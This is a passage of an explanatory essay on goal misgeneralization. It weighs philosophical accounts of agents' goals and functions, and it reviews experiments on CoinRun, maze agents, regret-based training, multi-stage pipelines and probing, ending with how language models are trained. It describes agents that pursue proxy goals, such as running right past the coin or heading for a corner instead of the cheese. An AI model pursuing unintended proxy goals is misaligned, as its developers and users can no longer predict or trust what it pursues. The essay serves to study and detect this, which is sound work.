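Another reply, which Artiga calls the Target of Selection Argument, relies on what would have evolved under different conditions. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles, but if small dark things had never been flies, frogs would not have evolved to snap at them. The link with flies is therefore more robust, so the frog represents flies. The same reasoning favors the coin as the agent's goal. If the coin had always been at the left end, the agent would have learned to go left, and if there had been no coin at the right end, it would not have learned to go there.

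Goode and Griffiths, whose criticism Artiga sets out, show that this reasoning goes too far. If flies had not enhanced fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did, so by the same argument frogs represent "fitness-enhancing thing", and so does every other animal with a representation. Applied to reinforcement learning, the argument gives every agent the same goal, reward. Artiga thinks Goode and Griffiths misdiagnose the error but agrees that the argument misuses Sober's distinction. A further problem for the coin agent is that these counterfactuals are about what different training would have produced, while an observer wants to know what *this* agent would do on a different level.

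Karen Neander focuses on causes instead of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on her theory, a perceptual system represents the things that selection favored it for responding to. A system can't have been favored for a sensitivity it never had. The frog's visual system has never responded to nutritional value, so its state represents something small, dark and moving, and a healthy frog isn't mistaken about a pellet. Neander's theory covers perception and would have to be extended to cover goals. It would then imply that a policy that never responded to the coin can't have the coin as its goal, whatever earned the reward. Of all the replies, this one comes closest to predicting what the agent does, because it depends on what the agent is sensitive to, but that also means nobody can apply it by reading the reward rule alone.

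Dretske's own solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, no fixed list of nearer signs can be what its state represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which completes the list. For a trained network, the list is complete once its developers freeze the weights. The idea is still useful. The CoinRun agent needed only one sign to find the coin, but an agent that had learned to use several independent signs would be harder to describe as following any one of them.

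We could also accept that there is no single answer. Nicholas Agar suggested that the frog represents small, dark, moving *food*. The equivalent for the agent is a coin at the right-hand end, a goal it can't satisfy in any level where the coin has been moved. Goode and Griffiths think different sciences can properly describe the same state in different ways. "Fly" may suit ecology and "moving black dot" neuroanatomy. Similarly, "coin" may suit an account of why training produced the policy, and "right" an account of how the network works. Artiga objects that this makes what the frog represents depend on the interests of whoever is describing it. He also denies that the candidates are one property described at different levels, as red and colored are. Anything red must be colored, but a small dark thing need not be a fly, and the right-hand end need not have a coin.

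In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan accepts that what selection or learning selected for is often vague, but argues that the vagueness is local. That seems right about CoinRun, where the doubt is mainly about whether training selected for reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level.

An example from Wright suggests a better way to describe the agent. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down with the time of day. According to Wright, the *goal* of this behavior is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can show with artificial lights, while its *function* is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that a behavior's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal.

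Wright used the artificial light, a separating case, to identify the goal, and he used the benefit to identify the function. By the same reasoning, getting the coin was the function of the coin agent's running, and the right-hand end was closer to being its goal. The explanation "it runs right because that gets the coin" is correct about the function, and the wrong prediction comes from taking that function to be the goal.

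### Does history make the goal what it is?

Whether separating cases identify an agent's goal is open to dispute. The answer depends on whether a goal's history is part of what makes it that goal or is only evidence about it. Okasha draws this distinction when discussing a dispute between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program controls it. Nagel objected that people recognize goal-directed behavior without ever seeing the program. Okasha answers that how people recognize goal-directedness is a different question from what makes something goal-directed. People do use causal history when they judge purposes, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since they could be using it only as evidence.

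Butlin holds that history does make the goal, and that a system has a goal only if it has the right kind of history of learning or selection. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but it can't succeed or fail at anything. A heart can succeed or fail at pumping, so it has a function, but it isn't an agent and has no goal. To have a goal, a system must have learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode of interaction with an environment.

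This requirement separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to label pictures of pandas "panda". Its label had no effect on which picture came next, so it has a function but no goal. Every move a game-playing agent makes changes what it will face next, and some moves are worth making only for what they make possible later.

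Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of making move *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) the estimated value of the best move in the next situation. Suppose a coin is worth 10 and *γ* is 0.9. The first time the agent reaches the coin, only the estimate for its last move rises. On a later attempt, that higher estimate raises the value of the move before it, and so on back toward the start. With enough practice on the same route, the last three moves come to be worth 8.1, 9 and 10. The early moves earn no reward themselves, and the agent learns to make them because of where they lead.

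The CoinRun agent was trained with a different algorithm, but that algorithm also passes credit back to earlier moves. Butlin's account therefore implies that the agent's goal is greater reward, and so the coin. On this account, the goal stays the same after the developers freeze the weights, because Butlin classifies an output by the process that produced it. When the agent runs past a coin, it is failing by its own standard rather than pursuing a different goal.

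The hardest case for this view is a second network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement-learning agent does. The two networks behave identically, but Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, and that describing what its moves are good for would only be a comment on where its training data came from. A copy of the CoinRun agent would run past the same coins as the original, but on Butlin's account only the original would be failing to reach its goal, because the copy would not have one.

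The robot arms that reached for where an object used to be learned from recorded demonstrations, so they resemble the mimic. Gopher, the language model that asked needless questions, does too, since Butlin denies that models trained only to predict text are agents. If he is right, these systems generalized badly but had no goals that could misgeneralize. The answer is less clear for models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, such as InstructGPT.

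Philosophers test historical views with Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, in which a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical replica of Davidson. His friends would not notice the difference when talking to Swampman, but Swampman has no history of learning or selection. Butlin accepts that such a being would not immediately be an agent. The equivalent for CoinRun is a network whose random starting weights happen to match the trained agent's exactly. It would play the same way and run past just as many coins, but it would have no goal.

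Many people find this conclusion about Swampman hard to believe. Defenders of historical theories, including Millikan and Neander, reply that intuition is a poor guide to what a thing is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical makeup would not be water, and Swampman's states might likewise only look like thoughts. Even if this reply succeeds, a goal in the historical sense makes no difference of its own to what a system will do next, because two systems with the same weights will behave alike whether or not either has a history.

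Butlin's account is meant only to distinguish the standards that apply to agents from those that apply to hearts and classifiers. He says it doesn't describe what it is for an animal to behave in a goal-directed way, or for a person to have a goal in mind. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something more, which one could reasonably call acting for reasons. The CoinRun agent has no such model. So "its goal is the coin" in Butlin's sense is compatible with "it heads right wherever the coin is", as long as nobody uses the first statement to predict what the agent will do.

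A more modest historical view assigns functions to the parts of a network without assigning goals. Natural selection works on populations that reproduce, and a network's weights don't reproduce. But Justin Garson argued in 2011, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, for a looser notion of selection that only requires a process to keep some things and not others. He was thinking of selection among neural structures. Nicholas Shea, whose work Butlin builds on, also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions. By this standard, the part of the network that produces running has the function of getting the agent to the coin, because that effect led training to preserve it.

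A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, but it's less clear that the network is malfunctioning when it runs past a coin. It is doing exactly what it did when training preserved it, and only the level has changed. Papineau says Neander is wrong to assume that a part of a healthy animal can't malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. People who agree with him can call the run past the coin a malfunction, while those who agree with Neander will say that the network is in working order and the level doesn't suit it.

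### Accounts that leave history out

On Cummins's account, a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the larger system, so its function depends on which capacity we consider. On the training levels, the disposition to run right contributes to the agent's capacity to get coins. When the coin is in the middle, the disposition contributes to the capacity to reach the far end and may get in the way of collecting the coin. On this account, there is no fact about which capacity the agent ought to have, so there is no standard it fails to meet. Critics see this as a weakness in biology, where doctors need to say that a heart is failing. Some who share Cummins's approach respond that biology can do without a notion of malfunction, and others define malfunction as statistically unusual functioning. The coin agent's behavior isn't unusual for agents trained in this way, so it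 would not be a malfunction by that definition either.

Interpretationism is a more direct rival to Butlin's view, because it is also about the goals of whole systems. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behavior is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. They emphasize that the view allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Dennett, who is closely associated with the view, wrote that anything whose behavior can be predicted well by treating it as having beliefs and desires is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

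*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the view to a language-model agent that plans a Valentine's Day party. Without the goal of holding a party, little would connect the agent's many conversations that day or explain why the party gradually took shape. In CoinRun, the goal of moving right likewise connects a series of jumps and dodges that would otherwise seem unrelated. The goal of getting the coin does too, if we consider only the training levels.

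But an interpretationist has to consider everything the agent is *disposed* to do, including on levels it has never played. This distinguishes interpretationism from judging by fit, although both ignore history. Behavior on the training levels is only a sample of the agent's dispositions, and here it is a misleading sample. Across all the agent's dispositions, "it wants to go right" explains more than "it wants the coin". The agent's goal was therefore something like moving right all along, and when it runs past the coin, it is successfully pursuing that goal.

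An interpretationist could instead say that the agent wants the coin but believes it is always further to the right. For this to fit the experiments, the agent would have to keep believing it while passing a coin in full view and after going through the wall where the coin had always been. That is possible, but beliefs so insensitive to evidence no longer help to explain what the agent does.

Interpretationism has more trouble with systems whose behavior doesn't form a steady pattern. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions for representation. Whether the models have dispositions to act depends on whether ChatGPT's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. The same doubt applies to the maze-solving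 network. If no short list of goals accounts for its choices between cheese and corner, an interpretationist should conclude that it has no definite goal, rather than that its goal is hidden.

Others would look for the goal inside the system. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a "Representationalist" approach, which searches a language model for inner representations that could constitute its beliefs and desires. In CoinRun, someone using this approach would have to choose between the actor's proxy and the critic's. The agent's behavior is a reason to prefer the actor's, but anyone who relies on it is no longer identifying the goal from representations alone.

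The remaining accounts start from the fact that AI systems are artifacts. A corkscrew gets its function from the people who make and use it, and perhaps a network does too. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 proposal, reports an objection by Hurshman (2024) that engineers don't design the inner parts of an opaque network and have no beliefs about how those parts work, so their intentions can't give the parts functions. If Hurshman is right, nobody can say that the part of the coin agent that drives it to the right is failing to do what its designers intended, because they had no intentions for that part. The designers can still complain that the whole agent doesn't do what they wanted.

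The 2026 proposal treats the parts of a system differently. Under it, a system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X, and a part has the function of doing whatever contributes to that, even if the designers don't know about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but under the proposal, forming those plates was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what people used it for.

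On this account, an agent that people use to collect coins has the function of collecting coins, and it malfunctions when it runs past a coin. This is a claimed advantage over Cummins's account, which can't distinguish a part that fails from a part that merely does something else. Another claimed advantage is over historical accounts, because researchers who study the inside of a model usually want to know how its parts help or hinder the task people now use it for, regardless of what training shaped those parts to do.

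However, a system's deployment function can change quickly. If someone entered the same CoinRun agent in a race to the right-hand end, its function would be to reach that end, and running past coins would no longer be a fault, even though the agent's weights and behavior would be the same. The drinking straws that became windchimes in Joo and colleagues' stories changed purpose in the same way. A deployment function determines what people may reasonably expect of a system, but it is not evidence that the system will do it.

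| Account | What the coin agent's goal or function is | How it classes running past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin: goals come from learning | Greater reward, and so the coin | Failure to reach its own goal |
| Garson and Shea: learned functions | The running has the function of reaching the coin | Unfulfilled function; a malfunction only if unsuitable surroundings can cause one |
| Cummins: present contribution | Whatever the running now contributes to the capacity under study | Neither a malfunction nor a goal of its own |
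| Interpretationism | Moving right | Successful pursuit of a different goal |
| Hurshman: opaque parts | No intended function for the parts | No malfunction of a part by its designers' standard |
| Deployment functions | Collecting coins, if people use it for that | Malfunction |

The name "goal misgeneralization" favors interpretationism, because it implies that the agent pursues a goal other than the intended one. On Butlin's account, the agent still has the intended goal but has become bad at reaching it, so the name would be wrong even though the behavior would be the same. Shah and colleagues' behavioral definition avoids part of this dispute.

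The behavioral sense of "goal" is the useful one for predicting an agent, and the agent's training history can be very good evidence of its goal in that sense. In the two-cue example, a person who knew the strengths of the cues, the starting weights and the position of the coin on every level could work out, without seeing the agent play, what it would do with the coin on the left. A person who knew only that the game rewarded collecting coins would predict the opposite.

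## Which facts about training predict what a small agent will pursue?

In the two-cue example, the strength of each cue is enough to calculate what the agent will do, but nobody can do this by hand for a network with millions of weights. Small agents take little compute to train, though, so researchers can change one fact about training at a time and see what the agents pursue.

### How many separating cases are enough?

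Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was randomly placed during training. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agents far less likely to run past the coin in the test, and randomizing more levels reduced this further. An observer who learns that even a few training levels had a randomly placed coin should be much more willing to believe that a CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin.

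In the maze experiment, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region at the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is surprising because, with all but the smallest regions, the cheese was usually not in the corner itself, so most training mazes were separating cases.

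This is probably because pursuing the proxy lost very little reward in these cases. An agent that heads for the corner and picks up any cheese it comes near will do well as long as the cheese is always close to the corner. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of the level loses the whole reward. So an observer needs to know both how many cases separated the proxy from the intended goal and how much reward pursuing the proxy lost in them.

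In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) include this loss in their definition. A level separates a proxy goal from the intended goal by an amount *C* if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return (total reward, with later rewards discounted) on the intended goal. A maze whose walls make the cheese unreachable does not separate the goals, wherever the cheese is, because no policy can earn any reward on the intended goal.

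They then prove that a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share *α* of the training levels separates the goals, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within *ε* of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most *α*. If *α* is no greater than *ε*, training may stop at this policy. For example, with 2% separating levels and a tolerance of 0.05, an agent could ignore the intended goal on every separating level and still count as fully trained.

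Friedl and colleagues' theorem about ambiguous training applies only if exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals. This one covers the more realistic case where training contains some evidence against the proxy, but too little to change the policy. It also proves only that misgeneralization is possible, and the CoinRun agents avoided it when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels.

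To find out how many separating levels agents need in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small mazes, each 13 squares wide. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish ends the episode. The third is a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from zero to 10%, and also tried 100% for comparison. They tested every agent almost entirely on separating levels.

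With ordinary training, in which levels come at random from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. Since 2% made such a difference in CoinRun, no percentage seems safe for an observer to rely on in every environment.

The dish maze also shows how much a cue's strength matters. An agent in this maze receives a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese's position. In the main experiment, six identical grids marked the dish's position, to make it more prominent. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, even agents with few separating levels were fairly good at finding the cheese. Adding more grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish. This is the two-cue example in a real network. The levels and rewards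 were the same throughout, so a record of where the cheese was and what earned reward would not have been enough to predict the difference.

Longer training can partly make up for a shortage of separating levels. When one level in 1,000 separated the cheese from the dish, agents gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps. The rarer these levels were, the less extra training helped, and ordinary training still did worse after 1,500 million steps than other methods did after 200 million.

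### Choosing levels by regret

Those other methods choose the training levels while the agent is learning. They use a quantity called regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets. For a policy *π* on a level *θ*,

*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max<sub>*π′*</sub> *V*(*π′*; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*)

where *V* is the expected return. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the agent ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, its regret will be high whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels until it learns to find the cheese. The designers don't need to know in advance what the proxy is.

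This kind of training aims for "minimax regret", meaning a policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within *ε* of this minimum cannot misgeneralize badly. Because the agent sees the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within *ε* of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training.

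Real programs only approximate this. The simpler of the two tested keeps 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also makes altered copies of these levels. Both require a value for the best possible return on each level. They can estimate it using the highest return the agent has achieved there or calculate it exactly, which is feasible only in simple mazes like these.

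In the corner maze, all of these methods produced agents that looked for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were separating cases. Ordinary training needed about 10%. When the more advanced program calculated the best return exactly, it did well in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the best return in keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom achieve a high return by luck on levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the best return on those levels and missed the ones that mattered.

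Training an agent on the levels where it scores lowest can fail because many of those levels may be impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the selected levels, and the agents learned little, even about ordinary levels. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has zero regret.

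The proof covers only levels that the program can find or make, and it assumes that the reward is correct on all of them. When the original levels included no separating cases, the methods worked only if the program could create some, for example by moving the cheese. Even some successful agents failed at particular cheese positions when the researchers tested them on 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was.

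Someone who knew only how often the original levels separated the goals would underestimate an agent trained this way. A record of the levels the agent practiced on is more useful for predicting what it will pursue.

### Several stages of training

The agents discussed so far had one reward throughout training. Many AI systems instead go through several stages with different rewards. Brown and Young call the whole sequence a training pipeline, and they ask how well a description of it predicts an agent's behavior in unfamiliar conditions.

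Brown and Young's agents learn from images of 8 × 8 mazes. An agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step. The objects come in three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. They used another 190 agents, for a total of 298, to study distractors, which are extra objects in the maze that earn nothing.

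Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. Brown and Young added the color green and two more shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair counts as one test environment.

A single score per object predicted 89.73% of the agents' held-out preferences. Those scores came from each agent's own choices between other pairs, so the figure measures how consistent an agent's preferences are. It doesn't show whether the agent's training predicts them.

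Some features of the training objects affected the agents' preferences much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest effect of any color or shape, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

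Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first to reach a blue diamond and later to reach a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. An observer who knew only about the most recent reward would have had no reason to expect this.

When the goals in the two training stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red cross after learning to go to a red object of another shape had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

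As a result, the order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less likely to value the cross shape if it belonged to the second goal than if it belonged to the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

Rewards during training can also provide evidence about what an agent will pursue. When the designers changed an agent's goal, its reward usually dropped and then recovered quickly. In some cases it did not drop, because the agent was already inclined to pursue a feature of the new goal. A steady reward after such a change is therefore some evidence that the agent didn't have to learn a new goal.

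### How "latent policy gradients" predicts a preference

Brown and Young turn these patterns into predictions with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. The steps are as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list *φ* with an entry for each of the four colors and six shapes. The entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
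2. Give the object a value *v* = *φ* · *S**w*. Here *w* is the list of ten numbers that change during training, and *S* is a fixed table of how strongly each feature affects learning and how far learning about one feature carries over to others.
3. Convert values into choices. The probability that the agent reaches object *a* rather than *b* or neither is e<sup>*v*<sub>a</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*v*<sub>a</sub></sup> + e<sup>*v*<sub>b</sub></sup> + 1).
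4. Go through the training stages in order. In each one, adjust *w* in 100 steps to make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. A setting *τ* stops this probability from getting too close to 1. The next stage begins with the *w* that the last one produced.
5. Use the final *w* to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

The table *S* has 55 adjustable entries. Adding *τ* and a starting value for *w* makes 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young choose them so that the predictions match the observed choices of a set of agents as closely as possible.

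For a stage without a distractor, the mathematics reduces to a simple rule. Training moves the value of the goal *g* to 1/*τ*, and the value of any other object *o* changes by

Δ*v*<sub>o</sub> = (1/*τ* − *v*<sub>g</sub>) × *M*(*o*, *g*) / *M*(*g*, *g*)

where *v*<sub>g</sub> is the goal's value at the start of the stage and *M*(*o*, *g*) = *φ*<sub>o</sub> · *SS*<sup>T</sup>*φ*<sub>g</sub> measures how similar the two objects are to the network. The first factor produces blocking. If earlier training has already given the new goal a high value, little change is needed, so the goal's new features gain little.

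Brown and Young's fitted numbers show how this works for a red cross and a red diamond. Their *τ* is 0.698, so each stage brings the value of its goal to about 1.43. The table below gives each feature's value if all values start at zero and each stage runs until its goal reaches 1.43. (The full method starts slightly lower.) An object's value is the sum of its color and shape values.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
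|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The cross shape is worth 0.97 to an agent trained only on the red cross, but 0.36 to one trained on the red diamond first. The second agent values a red diamond at 1.67 and a red cross at 1.43, so the calculation predicts that it will choose the diamond slightly more often, even though its latest training rewarded only the red cross. If an agent trains on the red cross first and the red diamond second, the cross shape keeps most of its value.

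### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young measure error by comparing the predicted probabilities *q* of the three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither) with the observed frequencies *p*. The error is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*), averaged over agents and pairs, and a perfect prediction scores zero. The middle column below gives the error on pipelines that the researchers held out when fitting the method. The last column gives the error on a harder test, in which they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two.

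| Information used | Held-out pipelines | Two-stage agents, from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| None (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All stages, but not their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| All stages in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |

Even when fitted directly to each agent's choices, a model that adds up feature values would have an error of at least 0.125. Using only the training pipeline, the method achieves about 88% of the improvement over guessing that such a model could make. The method also worked with distractors when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents trained without them. Its error was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for guessing.

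Ignoring the earlier stage makes the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference on average. Order matters more in the harder test, and it can matter a lot for a particular agent, as the cross and diamond example shows. But in half of the 96 two-stage pipelines without distractors, the two goals had no feature in common.

A simpler measure of the method is how often it correctly predicts which object the agent prefers. It did so for 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. However, Brown and Young had fitted the method to these same agents' choices, so it may do a little worse on new pipelines.

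The method needs more than a training record. Brown and Young learned the contents of *S* by watching other agents choose between unfamiliar objects, so an observer who has never seen similar agents outside their training conditions would have no values for *S*. The observer must also supply the list of features. A list of colors and shapes would not help with the CoinRun agent, because it leaves out the right-hand end of the level. Brown and Young also note that they used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages of training. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

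### Agents with the same training and different goals

Brown and Young trained only one agent on each pipeline, so they can't tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied this by repeating the same training with different random seeds. Their agents behaved similarly toward the yellow line they had learned to reach, but split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one.

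To look for rarer differences, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White shows up in the image's red, green and blue channels, so an agent could use any of them to find the line. The researchers then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Two had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue. Another moved less efficiently than a random agent when both lines had only one color channel.

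Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected less variation when they trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, because this line appears only in the red grid. Yet these agents again split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers can't explain why.

All the agents in each of these groups had the same reward, type of maze and length of training. The seed is also part of an agent's training history, but no one knows how to predict from a seed whether an agent will prefer green. An observer with the complete record could repeat the training, but would still have to test the resulting copy to find out what it pursues.

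Chance doesn't always matter this much. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents misgeneralized in the same way across several seeds. Perhaps this is because the direction in CoinRun is a much easier cue to learn than the coin. The red and green grids are about equally good for finding a yellow line, so small accidents early in training may decide which one an agent uses. If so, the seed should matter most when training offers two cues of similar strength.

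Training a few more agents would reveal a common split but probably not a rare one. If one agent in 512 behaves oddly, a batch of ten has about a 2% chance of including one like it.

### What looking inside the network adds

When an agent's training history is consistent with several goals, an observer can examine the trained network. Mini and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023 with the mouse that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They had found eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze.

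The swap changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry a little other information.

The researchers also measured how well they could steer the mouse by editing these channels. For every square in a set of mazes without cheese, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network would make each move on the direct path to that square. Editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The mouse was harder to steer toward squares far from the route to the top right corner.

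The edits show that cheese does attract this mouse, and that the attraction competes with a pull toward the corner. The training record could not show this, because the cheese was always near the corner and a network that ignored cheese entirely would also fit the record. An observer would still have to watch the mouse at forks to find out whether it usually goes toward the cheese or the corner.

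More recent studies have found information about goals inside language models and similar networks by using a "probe", a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid world. The records had no subgoal labels, but a simple probe could identify the subgoals from activity in the deeper layers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a probe estimated how far the language model GPT-OSS-20B was from its goal in a grid world, with an average error of about three steps.

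A successful probe doesn't show that a network has calculated the quantity the probe predicts, let alone that the network uses it to choose moves. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a probe predicted the distance to the goal of a maze almost perfectly from a trained network's representation, but did just as well from the goal's bare coordinates or a random transformation of them. In a fixed maze, the goal's position determines its distance from everywhere else, so a powerful probe can calculate the distance itself. Mini and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed their network's activity and saw its behavior change.

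Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains decision trees, which are series of if-then tests, and includes a case study on using them to detect goal misgeneralization. If a tree is small enough, an observer could check whether any test refers to the goal's position.

### What to ask about an agent's training

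The questions below are ranked roughly by how much their answers should change an observer's prediction. The ranking is a judgment, because the experiments used different agents and measured different things.

1. How many of the levels that the agent practiced on were separating cases, and how much reward did the proxy lose in them? Random coins in 2% of levels greatly improved CoinRun agents, while cheese that was merely near the corner left the location proxy in place.
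2. How strongly does each cue register with this kind of network? Extra grids for the dish made agents more likely to pursue it, with the same levels and rewards.
3. What did every stage of training reward? Brown and Young's error on held-out pipelines was 0.207 when they used only the last stage and 0.155 when they used all of them.
4. What did agents with other random seeds do in separating cases? Agents trained to find the same yellow line split over red and green.
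5. How did the designers choose the levels, and how long did training last? Selecting levels by regret made very rare separating cases count, and longer training helped a little in the dish maze.
6. In what order did the stages come? This is worth asking mainly when their goals had a feature in common, because the agent may have learned little about whatever was new in the later one.

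## What can training records show about the goals of language models?

A language model is trained in several stages with different aims. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the Internet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes the network on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses to prompts with a mixture of reward signals.

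Some of these signals come from people who choose the better of two answers. Developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate those choices. Other signals come from tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test.

| Stage | What the training favors | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predicting the next word | Documents |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Imitating the example responses | Prompts, responses and how someone produced them |
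| Preference ratings | Answers like those that raters chose | Pairs of answers, the choices and the reward model |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Answers that score well | Tasks, attempts, scores and the grading program |

Developers can also save checkpoints, copies of the model at different points in training. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after pre-training, so the later rows of the table are becoming more important.

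### Predicting errors from the training task

In 2023, GPT-4 could often decode a message with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet. An observer might well have concluded that it was applying the cipher's rule. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead used the training task to predict how such systems would perform. They predicted that a system trained on Internet text would do better at tasks that are common there, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.

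In Internet text, shift ciphers with a shift of 13 are over 100 times more common than those with a shift of 12. When researchers gave GPT-4 a harmless sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

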